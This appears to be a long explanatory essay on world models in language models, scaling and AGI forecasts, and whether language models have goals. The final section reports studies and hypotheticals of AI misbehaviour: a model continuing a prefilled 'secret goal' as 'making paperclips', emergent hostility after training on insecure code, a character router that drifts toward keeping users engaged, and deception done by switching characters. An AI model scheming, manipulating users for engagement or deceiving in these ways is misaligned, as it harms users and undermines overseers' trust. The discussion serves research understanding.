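A language model might predict text about the world very well without an internal model of the world, just as a fisherman with a tide table can predict tomorrow's high tide without knowing that the moon affects the tides.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. For example, if a lift starts on the ground floor, the sequences "up" and "up, up, down" both leave it on the first floor. A system with a model of the lift should therefore give the same answer after either sequence to any new question about where the lift is. A system without one might only have learned that "down" never comes first.

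The best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves without showing it a board. They then tried to read the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers using a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of those numbers. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that the probe was over 99% accurate, and adds that other researchers found representations of geographic space and calendar time in the language model Llama 2. The Othello network's internal board also supports predictions for positions that could never arise in a real game, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), so memorised games can't explain those predictions.

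Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether such knowledge carries over to new tasks. They simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of coordinates, 20 billion tokens in all. It predicted the orbits of unfamiliar planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

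They then trained the same network a little further, to output the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula to fit its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on one of the masses and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

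The results on Othello were more mixed. When several kinds of network were trained to write out the board, their boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks seemed to have kept only as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves. That was still useful for the new task of saying which colour had more tiles, where a transformer already trained on moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

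The methods used in these experiments support different conclusions:

| Method | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing predictions | The model gets the right answers | How it gets them |
| Reading internal numbers with a probe | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Changing the internal numbers | The model uses the information for this prediction | Whether it would use it elsewhere |
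| Training briefly on a new task | The knowledge carries over | If it fails, whether the knowledge was there but hard to reach |

The orbit network learned from coordinates rather than written language, so its failure is weak evidence about what models can learn from text. Vafa and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them. They asked the models to predict the force at the other moments, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, which shows that a model that can recite Newton's law can still fail to recognise it in data. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025.

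### Why the orbit model failed

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. A network has to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The trained network had learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. Without accurate distances, it couldn't compute gravity. In a simpler test with waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the amount of data needed grows with the number of bins. By their formula, mapping ten times as many bins equally well takes about 14 times as much data.

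They then gave a network the coordinates as plain numbers. At first its small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs.

Even so, the network didn't find Newton's law. When it was given 100 earlier positions, its internal numbers encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9. Like Kepler, it fit a curve and continued it. When it was given only two positions, which are all that Newton's law requires, it encoded the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force.

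The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions, so pressure to predict well doesn't necessarily lead a network to the deeper explanation and may lead it away from that explanation. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they were looking for when they chose to show a network two positions. Researchers wouldn't have that knowledge to guide them when training a network on something nobody understands yet.

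### Keeping track of a story

The evidence is more favourable for ordinary language. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which characters carry objects between places, and asked where one object ended up. The reader has to update a picture of the scene, because the last place mentioned may have nothing to do with that object.

When people chose between possible answers, they were right 79% of the time. A language model was counted as right if it gave the right ending a higher probability than a wrong one. Pythia models matched people at 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 90%. Two models with about 70 billion weights were almost always right, however many objects moved. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words made little difference, so the models weren't relying on where such things are usually found. The comparison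 favours the models, because people had at most 40 seconds to read each story, while a model has the whole text available when it answers.

The Pythia models are base models, so next-token prediction on text was enough to teach them to follow a simple physical situation. In a second family, OLMo 2, further training to follow instructions didn't improve scores on this measure. At least for actions described in words, LeCun went too far when he told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of actions.

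*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lepori and colleagues, who argued that a model may build an internal representation from its prompt but still be unable to use it for later predictions.

### Symbols and signals

LeCun's 2026 claim is narrower than his claim that text can never be enough. He accepts that language models work for code and mathematics because, as he told Gamble, manipulating symbols there is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". But he thinks they fail on continuous, noisy data such as video and sensor readings. A program consists of tokens from a finite list, and changing one can matter a great deal, whereas most small changes to the millions of measurements in a camera image don't matter.

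The reason he gave The Decoder, that a video has no finite list of possible continuations, would also count against language models if taken literally. A passage of 1,000 tokens, each chosen from a list of 50,000, has more possible versions than anyone could write down (the number has about 4,700 digits), but language models can still generate one by predicting a token at a time. Software could treat an image the same way, predicting one pixel at a time from 256 possible shades.

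Predicting pixels would go wrong because the loss counts every pixel equally. In a video of a child running past a tree, thousands of leaves move unpredictably, and a network can lower its loss by predicting the leaves slightly better while learning nothing about where the child is going. Text has irrelevant detail too, such as whether the writer chose "big" or "large", but much less of it. The orbit experiments fit this narrower claim fairly well, since cutting continuous positions into tokens did real damage. Liu and colleagues partly repaired that damage while keeping the transformer and still having it predict one step at a time.

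### What robots can do

LeCun expects the weakness to show in robots. According to The Korea Herald's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training.

A month later, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is well beyond a laboratory demonstration, but a factory line is much more orderly than a kitchen, and the robot still failed once in every 25 attempts.

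The same month, Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that language models are useless for real signals, although a simulator is cleaner than the real world.

Neither result shows that text alone is enough. Gemini models learn from images, audio and video as well as text, and the robotics versions also learn from recordings of robots at work. OpenAI's general models have learned from images for years. These systems may have learned to understand instructions from text but learned about space from the other data, and the success rates can't separate the effects of the two sources.

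The extra data are also expensive. Most robot models of this kind turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Gamble explains that the best training data come from skilled operators steering robots by remote control, so the supply depends on how many robots and operators a company has. A model trained on one robot arm also often needs a lot of adjustment before it works on another. LeCun expects models that predict what will happen to avoid both problems, since they can learn how objects fall from any video.

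Quentin Garrido, a researcher at Yann LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, proposed combining the two approaches in factory robots. One model would predict the results of an action, and another would quickly choose the movements (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*).

LeCun also points out, according to IT之家, that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. But by his calculation, a seventeen-year-old has taken in more than 400 terabytes of visual data before the first lesson. The comparison suggests that people make very good use of experience from outside the task. It doesn't rule out that a model could learn to drive with enough text, video and practice, and the leading developers are already training on all three.

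## Whether more scale leads to general intelligence

More text, video and practice will presumably keep improving AI systems in some ways. LeCun concludes that no amount of scaling will make them generally intelligent. Whether he is right depends partly on how general intelligence is defined.

### What would count

Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped coin the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), now distinguishes two levels of it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. To test for minimal AGI, Legg would give a system all the typical tasks. If it passed, teams of people with full access to it would spend months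 looking for weak points, and it would count as AGI if they found none.

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, says general intelligence requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has proposed an "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

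Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, sets a narrower standard, the ability to solve most problems that can be solved on paper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an economic definition. LeCun rejects the word "general" and looks at how little training a system needs for a new task.

| Whose definition | What a system must do | The best systems of late 2026 |
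|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Solve most problems that can be solved on paper | Close, and arguably already there |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Do what most people can, with no weak points after months of searching | Not there, since testers still find weak points quickly |
| Hassabis | Match the full range of human abilities | Extraordinary in mathematics, uneven elsewhere |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat nine in ten professionals on 90% of the desk work in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Not there |
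| LeCun | Learn a new task with little or no training | Weak compared with people |

On Legg's scale, ordinary competence comes first and exceptional achievement later. Current systems have partly reversed that order. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, an achievement at the "full" end of the scale, but still failed at office tasks that a competent employee can do.

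Definitions of AGI also shift. Legg once described it as doing better than a typical person at nearly every mental task that people can normally do. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, complained that this subtly redefined the term and moved the goalposts. Others had changed the definition further. *Position* (2026), which argues that AGI will come from systems of cooperating agents, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that that year's models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

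Two recent proposals would replace the yes-or-no question with a profile of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as the standard and takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human intelligence built on decades of test results. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a DeepMind group that includes Legg, also measure systems against human cognitive abilities, because they think the lack of a clear framework "fuels subjective claims". Researchers can use such a profile to ask which abilities scaling improves and which it doesn't.

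### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers who train many models of different sizes find that the loss falls along a smooth curve. A common formula for the curve is

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula to over 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and got

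loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constants depend on the text and how it is split into tokens, but the shape is similar. The table starts with a billion-parameter model, and each later row multiplies both model size and data by ten. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so each row takes about a hundred times as much compute as the one above.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Improvement |
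|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.13 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.034 | 0.077 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each hundredfold increase in training compute reduces the loss by about half as much as the previous one. A loss of 2.58 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. That number falls to about 6 in the last row, and it would still be 5.4 with unlimited model size and data.

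People have drawn opposite conclusions from such curves. *Position* quotes DeepMind researchers who wrote in 2022 that an agent capable of a very large number of tasks "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". The paper accepts that scaling works, but treats the scaling laws as evidence of an inevitable bottleneck. The curves alone don't show which view is right, because the size of an improvement in loss is a poor guide to its value.

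### What a falling loss leaves open

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a difficult deduction, and a larger model gives each of these tokens a probability of 90%, where a smaller model gave it 1%. That is a dramatic new ability, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.00045. The formula gives only the total improvement. The 0.11 in the last row of the table could come from about 245 abilities of that size, or from thousands of tiny gains in predicting spelling, football scores and the house style of newspapers.

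As with the Tower of Hanoi, success on a whole task can jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy per step raises the chance of completing a 20-step task without error from 12% to 82%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because the scoring is all-or-nothing, and that they look gradual under a score that gives partial credit. This helps explain the jumps but doesn't make them easy to forecast from the loss, and a client who needs the finished job still cares about the all-or-nothing score.

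In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that scaling laws cover only how well a model predicts text, and that no law covers which abilities emerge. Past successes therefore don't guarantee future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected developers to run short of good training data, and noted that companies were competing to make models smaller and cheaper. They concluded that scaling alone had virtually no chance of leading to AGI.

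### Running short of text

The last row of the table uses 20 trillion tokens, which by LeCun's count is most of the public text on the internet. The next row would need 200 trillion. If the data stayed at 20 trillion, even an infinitely large model would remove only the size penalty of 0.034, leaving the loss at 1.77.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated a larger supply in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024). They put the usable stock at the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, counting the repeated use of text that models can usefully train on more than once. Their median date for using it up was 2028. On either estimate, human text alone will soon be insufficient to add more rows to the table.

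Developers responded by spending more computing power on reinforcement learning and on longer chains of thought. Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of training text because the model writes its own, but someone has to supply problems with a verifier, and those are also in short supply. The model also learns much less from each token. Pre-training provides a right answer for every token, whereas an attempt in reinforcement learning may run to 10,000 tokens and receive a single mark of right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information.

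Longer thinking requires no new training data, but the user pays for it with every question. It too has diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in thinking adds ten percentage points to a score, a gain of twenty points takes a hundred times as much thinking. Using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, Toby Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

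None of this has stopped progress so far. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) attributes this progress to pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and the software that turns models into agents. Todd predicted in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and finds that they have done so up to October 2026. Part of the progress may be a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of the cost of training, so developers could multiply spending on it many times before it cost as much as pre-training. After that, scaling up further costs as much as the table shows.

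### Sutskever, Sutton and the defenders of scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its longtime chief scientist, did as much as anyone to make scaling the industry's strategy. In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced the text. He thought prediction might even take models beyond human ability, because a model that had learned how people behave could work out what an unusually wise person would say, even if no such person had ever written anything.

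In late 2025, Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with very large computers. He no longer thought that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. The main reason he gave was that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but has a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He doesn't fully agree with LeCun, since he still thinks scaled prediction achieved a great deal, but he doubts that more of the same will fix generalisation.

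Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a deeper objection. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and defenders of scaling have quoted it ever since. But in a September 2025 interview, also with Patel, Sutton said that language models go against this lesson because they depend so heavily on what people have written. They learn what a person would say next rather than what will happen next, and in ordinary use nothing that happens afterwards changes them. An animal, by contrast, keeps adjusting to the results of its actions throughout its life.

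Reinforcement learning on verified answers partly addresses this objection. A model that writes a program that fails, and then becomes less likely to write it that way again, has learned from experience. But this experience comes mostly from tests and proof checkers, and the learning stops when training ends, so an agent that works out a company's filing system on Monday has to reread its notes about it on Tuesday.

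Defenders of scaling mostly argue from past results. In his debate with LeCun, Adam Brown cited both test scores and what researchers had found inside the networks. According to The Decoder, he said that models develop internal pathways for doing mathematics that nobody programmed. If training produces such pathways when they are useful for prediction, Brown sees no reason to expect this to stop at a particular level. His argument is stronger than one based on a trend alone because it includes a mechanism, but it gives no way to tell which pathways the next round of scaling will produce.

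### What researchers answer in surveys

People who say that most experts reject scaling are usually referring to one survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The society published it in March 2025 with a panel's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

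The question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only those. "Scaling up" may suggest just making the same thing bigger, so a researcher who expected AGI within ten years from language models plus several new ideas could honestly have answered "very unlikely".

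Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, so the percentages for a topic describe people interested enough to pick it. The survey is also old, since the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and agents could do little. In the reasoning section, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind Marcus favours. But in the mathematical results of 2026, neural networks found the proofs and symbolic software chiefly checked them.

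The panel's reasons hold up better today than the percentage. The Decoder's report lists poor long-term planning, the inability to keep learning, and the lack of a structured memory for past events. Planning has improved a great deal since then. The points about learning and memory are close to Sutton's complaint.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. These forecasts are about when AGI will come, so they don't show whether the forecasters expect it from scaling or from a completely new architecture.

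Other forecasts are much earlier. As of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI an average 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Legg had long given even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. In late November 2026, he provisionally put the chance of it arriving before that year at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Some of the spread comes from differing definitions, since Legg's minimal AGI could arrive decades before a system that beats nine in ten professionals in every field.

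The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than definitions do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047 (the median date had been 2060 the year before). When the 2023 survey asked nearly the same question about occupations instead of tasks, the median was 2116, 69 years later.

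### How the forecasts have done

Experts' predictions of when AGI will arrive can't be checked yet, but their shorter-term forecasts can. In October 2026, Todd checked forecasts for the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked well.

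| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
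| An unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about the tests in the first two rows. Even late in 2025, the median expert expected a score of only 14% in 2026 on the hard programming problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd had given the result in the last row a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw it, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

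Todd attributes part of the error to forecasters who saw a test score rise by two points and expected only two more. A rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

This record should lower confidence in anyone who says progress is about to stop, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is close. Most of the misses are on tests with answers that a computer can check, where reinforcement learning works best. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there has been none. The list also includes nothing about learning from little data, an ability that LeCun and Sutskever say current models lack.

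### Tests on real work

Exam-style tests leave out much of what people do for a living. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and people judge whether each agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

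That is four doublings in 13 months. Nobody designed these projects to suit a language model, and the agent has no verifier to consult, so the result is much harder to dismiss than an exam score. But on nearly three projects in five, the best agent's work was still worse than the freelancer's.

The same month, Epoch AI tested six models against a higher standard, the one it expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it gave them tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of it and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre.

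An average of 82% with no passes suggests that the work was mostly good but always lacked something. Epoch found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could limit further progress. Where no verifier exists, developers use models to judge the answers that other models learn from, and a judge with this bias would reward worse answers.

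The two tests agree more than they first appear to. Current systems are much better at freelance projects, which usually come with a brief that spells out what the client wants, than at research, where they would have to decide what is worth finding out. Legg's test allows months of searching for tasks that a system fails, but an afternoon would be enough to find some in research.

### How much of the gain comes from scaled prediction

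It would be easy to tell how much each stage of training contributes if developers published results for every stage. The leading companies don't, but one Chinese developer did. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) reports that a base model with 671 billion parameters scored 15.6% on a competition mathematics exam. Reinforcement learning raised this to 71.0%, without first training the model on worked examples. The base model was the same in both cases, so none of the 55-point gain came from scaling up next-token prediction.

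The same paper also gives a reason to credit prediction more. When the researchers applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a base model with 32 billion parameters, it reached only 47.0%. The two base models differed in more than size, so the 24-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of scale. But a better base model evidently benefits more from the same later training.

Reinforcement learning achieves nothing on a network without pre-training. A network with random weights that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 will practically never produce a correct solution, so there is nothing to reinforce. Learning to predict human text makes the first successes likely enough to reward. Because the contributions of pre-training and reinforcement learning multiply, neither accounts for a definite percentage of the result.

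The timing suggests that the additions mattered a lot. Todd notes that progress has been faster since 2024, and attributes some forecasting errors to the assumption that it would return to the older trend. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. But computing power and spending also grew quickly over the same period, so we can't separate the causes from the dates alone.

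Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore probably right that scaling alone wouldn't be enough, but many people who relied on such arguments were still badly wrong about what would happen next. LeCun's conclusion has the same gap. He argues that each fault lies in the method, which scaling doesn't change, but companies changed the method while they scaled. If developers enabled an agent to keep learning after deployment, either by finding a safe way to update its weights or just by giving it a good enough text memory, that system would have been built from a language model. If learning as quickly as a person requires an architecture that doesn't start from predicting tokens, LeCun and Sutton will have been right about what was still missing in 2026.

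## Whether a language model has goals

LeCun's fourth premise is that language models have no explicit goals that operators could hold them to. Many people who fear an AI takeover assume nearly the opposite, that a capable enough model will have goals and they may be the wrong ones. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because people use "goal" to mean several different things.

Behaviour is goal-directed if a system chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, and changes those actions when circumstances change. For example, a taxi driver heading to the airport takes the tunnel after finding the bridge closed. An empty taxi that rolls downhill and happens to stop outside the terminal does not meet this definition.

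### Four things called a goal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play chess as Viktor, a hustler who loses the first game on purpose so his opponent will bet more on the second. The model writes Viktor's moves and remarks, and at move 20 Viktor pretends to overlook an attack on his queen. Viktor is a persona, a character with traits and aims that a language model can simulate in text.

| What people call a goal | In this game | Where it is |
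|---|---|---|
| The loss minimised in training | Giving a high probability to the token that really came next | In the training program, which isn't running during the game |
| The task in the prompt | Playing a convincing Viktor | In the text the user typed |
| The aim of the persona | Losing without arousing suspicion | In the character |
| A lasting aim of the model | Winning at chess, perhaps, or keeping users talking, or nothing at all | In the weights, so it would show whatever the prompt |

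Giving away the queen serves both Viktor's aim and the user's task. The move doesn't show whether the model has a lasting aim, since a model without one could have written it too. To tell the four apart, the user has to change one thing at a time. If the user makes Viktor a man who must win to pay his rent, and the model starts playing well, the wish to lose belonged to the character. If the games kept drifting toward a rematch whatever character and task the user chose, that would be evidence of a lasting aim.

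Training uses the loss to shape a model's weights, but nothing calculates the loss when the model is in use. People often mistake it for a goal of the model, as when they say that the model "only wants to predict the next token". A nurse's exam marks similarly shaped what she knows, but she isn't trying to raise them when she treats a patient.

### The predictor as a rule that runs characters

A few months before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators* (2022), an essay about what kind of thing a base model is. Its argument has five premises.

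1. Pre-training rewards a model only for matching the probabilities of the next token. It doesn't reward any result that the text might bring about.

2. A model that does this well has learned a rule for how situations in text develop. Applying the rule again and again runs a situation forward, as a physicist's equations run an orbit forward.

3. Such a rule is neutral about what it runs. The laws of physics govern ambitious people and rocks alike. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics don't know the material, although they governed every movement of her pen.

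4. Text contains characters with every sort of aim, and also timestamps and other passages with no aim behind them. A good predictor can therefore run characters with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to its own limit.

5. Pre-training gives the predictor no reason to steer events. The model only ever sees text that already exists, so nothing it outputs can make the next passage easier to predict.

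Janus concludes from these premises that goals belong to the characters and not to the predictor. The same base model can write both Viktor's moves and his opponent's, and it can end the scene, which also ends Viktor.

The fifth premise counts against the common suspicion that a model trained to predict will try to make the world more predictable. But the premise concerns what training rewards, and a network might still learn something else. janus allows for this by limiting the claim to models that have learned the objective they were trained on. The argument also doesn't make the characters harmless, since a simulated fraudster can send real emails if software carries out what it writes.

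The bigger limitation is that the argument covers only base models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model based on how its own attempts turn out, so the first and fifth premises no longer hold. Janus left open what happens to the characters then.

### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, extended this picture to finished chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate a huge number of people, fictional characters and fictional machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant, and people who talk to Claude are mostly talking to it. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to ascribe beliefs and wishes to the Assistant, even if it would be a mistake to ascribe them to the network.

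To simulate a character well, a model has to simulate what the character wants. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know.

This account helps explain some odd chatbot behaviour. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how Anthropic's training could have rewarded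 an interest in them. The model was probably writing what a scheming AI in a story would say. A goal that a model states may therefore belong to a character it is playing.

The account also explains why training a model to write insecure code can make it hostile in unrelated conversations, since a person who writes insecure code is more likely to be hostile. Evidence from inside the networks also supports the account. Researchers can identify features, which are recurring patterns in a network's internal numbers that correspond to concepts. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Another study found a direction in the internal numbers that tracks how much a model is acting as an assistant. This direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

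This evidence has two weaknesses. Researchers may find it easier to recognise features that come from human text, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the observations also came before the account was named, so correct predictions of new results would be stronger evidence for it.

### Where the agency might lie

Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them. They describe a range of views on whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in a chatbot, and they don't claim to know the answer.

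On the operating system view, the network runs the Assistant character as a computer runs a program and has no goals of its own. If so, anyone who fully understood the character would understand the chatbot. The masked shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, is the opposite extreme. On this view, the network itself is an agent with alien goals that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop.

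The actor view holds that another human-like character is playing the Assistant. This actor might set its own aims aside while in the role, or it might slip them in, like an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. The chess game already has one layer of acting, since the Assistant is playing Viktor.

The router view lies between the extremes. Post-training may give the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to run, and that mechanism can produce a drive that none of the characters has. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot trained to keep users engaged, and some invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose the model can play a scholar, who holds a user's interest in 20% of exchanges, a comedian, who does so in 50%, and a gossip, who does so in 90%. It keeps the same character after a successful exchange and switches to one of the other two at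 random after a failure. So it drops the scholar 80% of the time, the comedian 50% and the gossip 10%, and in the long run it spends time on them in the proportions

1/0.8 : 1/0.5 : 1/0.1 = 1.25 : 2 : 10

The model uses the gossip for about 75% of the conversation, the comedian for 15% and the scholar for 9%. Users stay interested in 77% of exchanges, compared with 53% if the model used the three equally. The scholar aims to explain things, the comedian to get a laugh and the gossip to pass on news. The system behaves as if it were trying to keep the user talking, although none of the three has that aim.

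A router could deceive people without any character telling a lie. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up, and Bob would be telling the truth when he says he doesn't know. Someone checking the characters for dishonesty would find none in the second case.

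A router poses limited danger because it is much simpler than the characters it chooses among. Its "aim" will probably be something training visibly rewarded, and it may stop working in unfamiliar situations.

Observations of current models don't settle which view is right. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. This fits the operating system view, since there was no sign of a hidden agent when the Assistant was absent.

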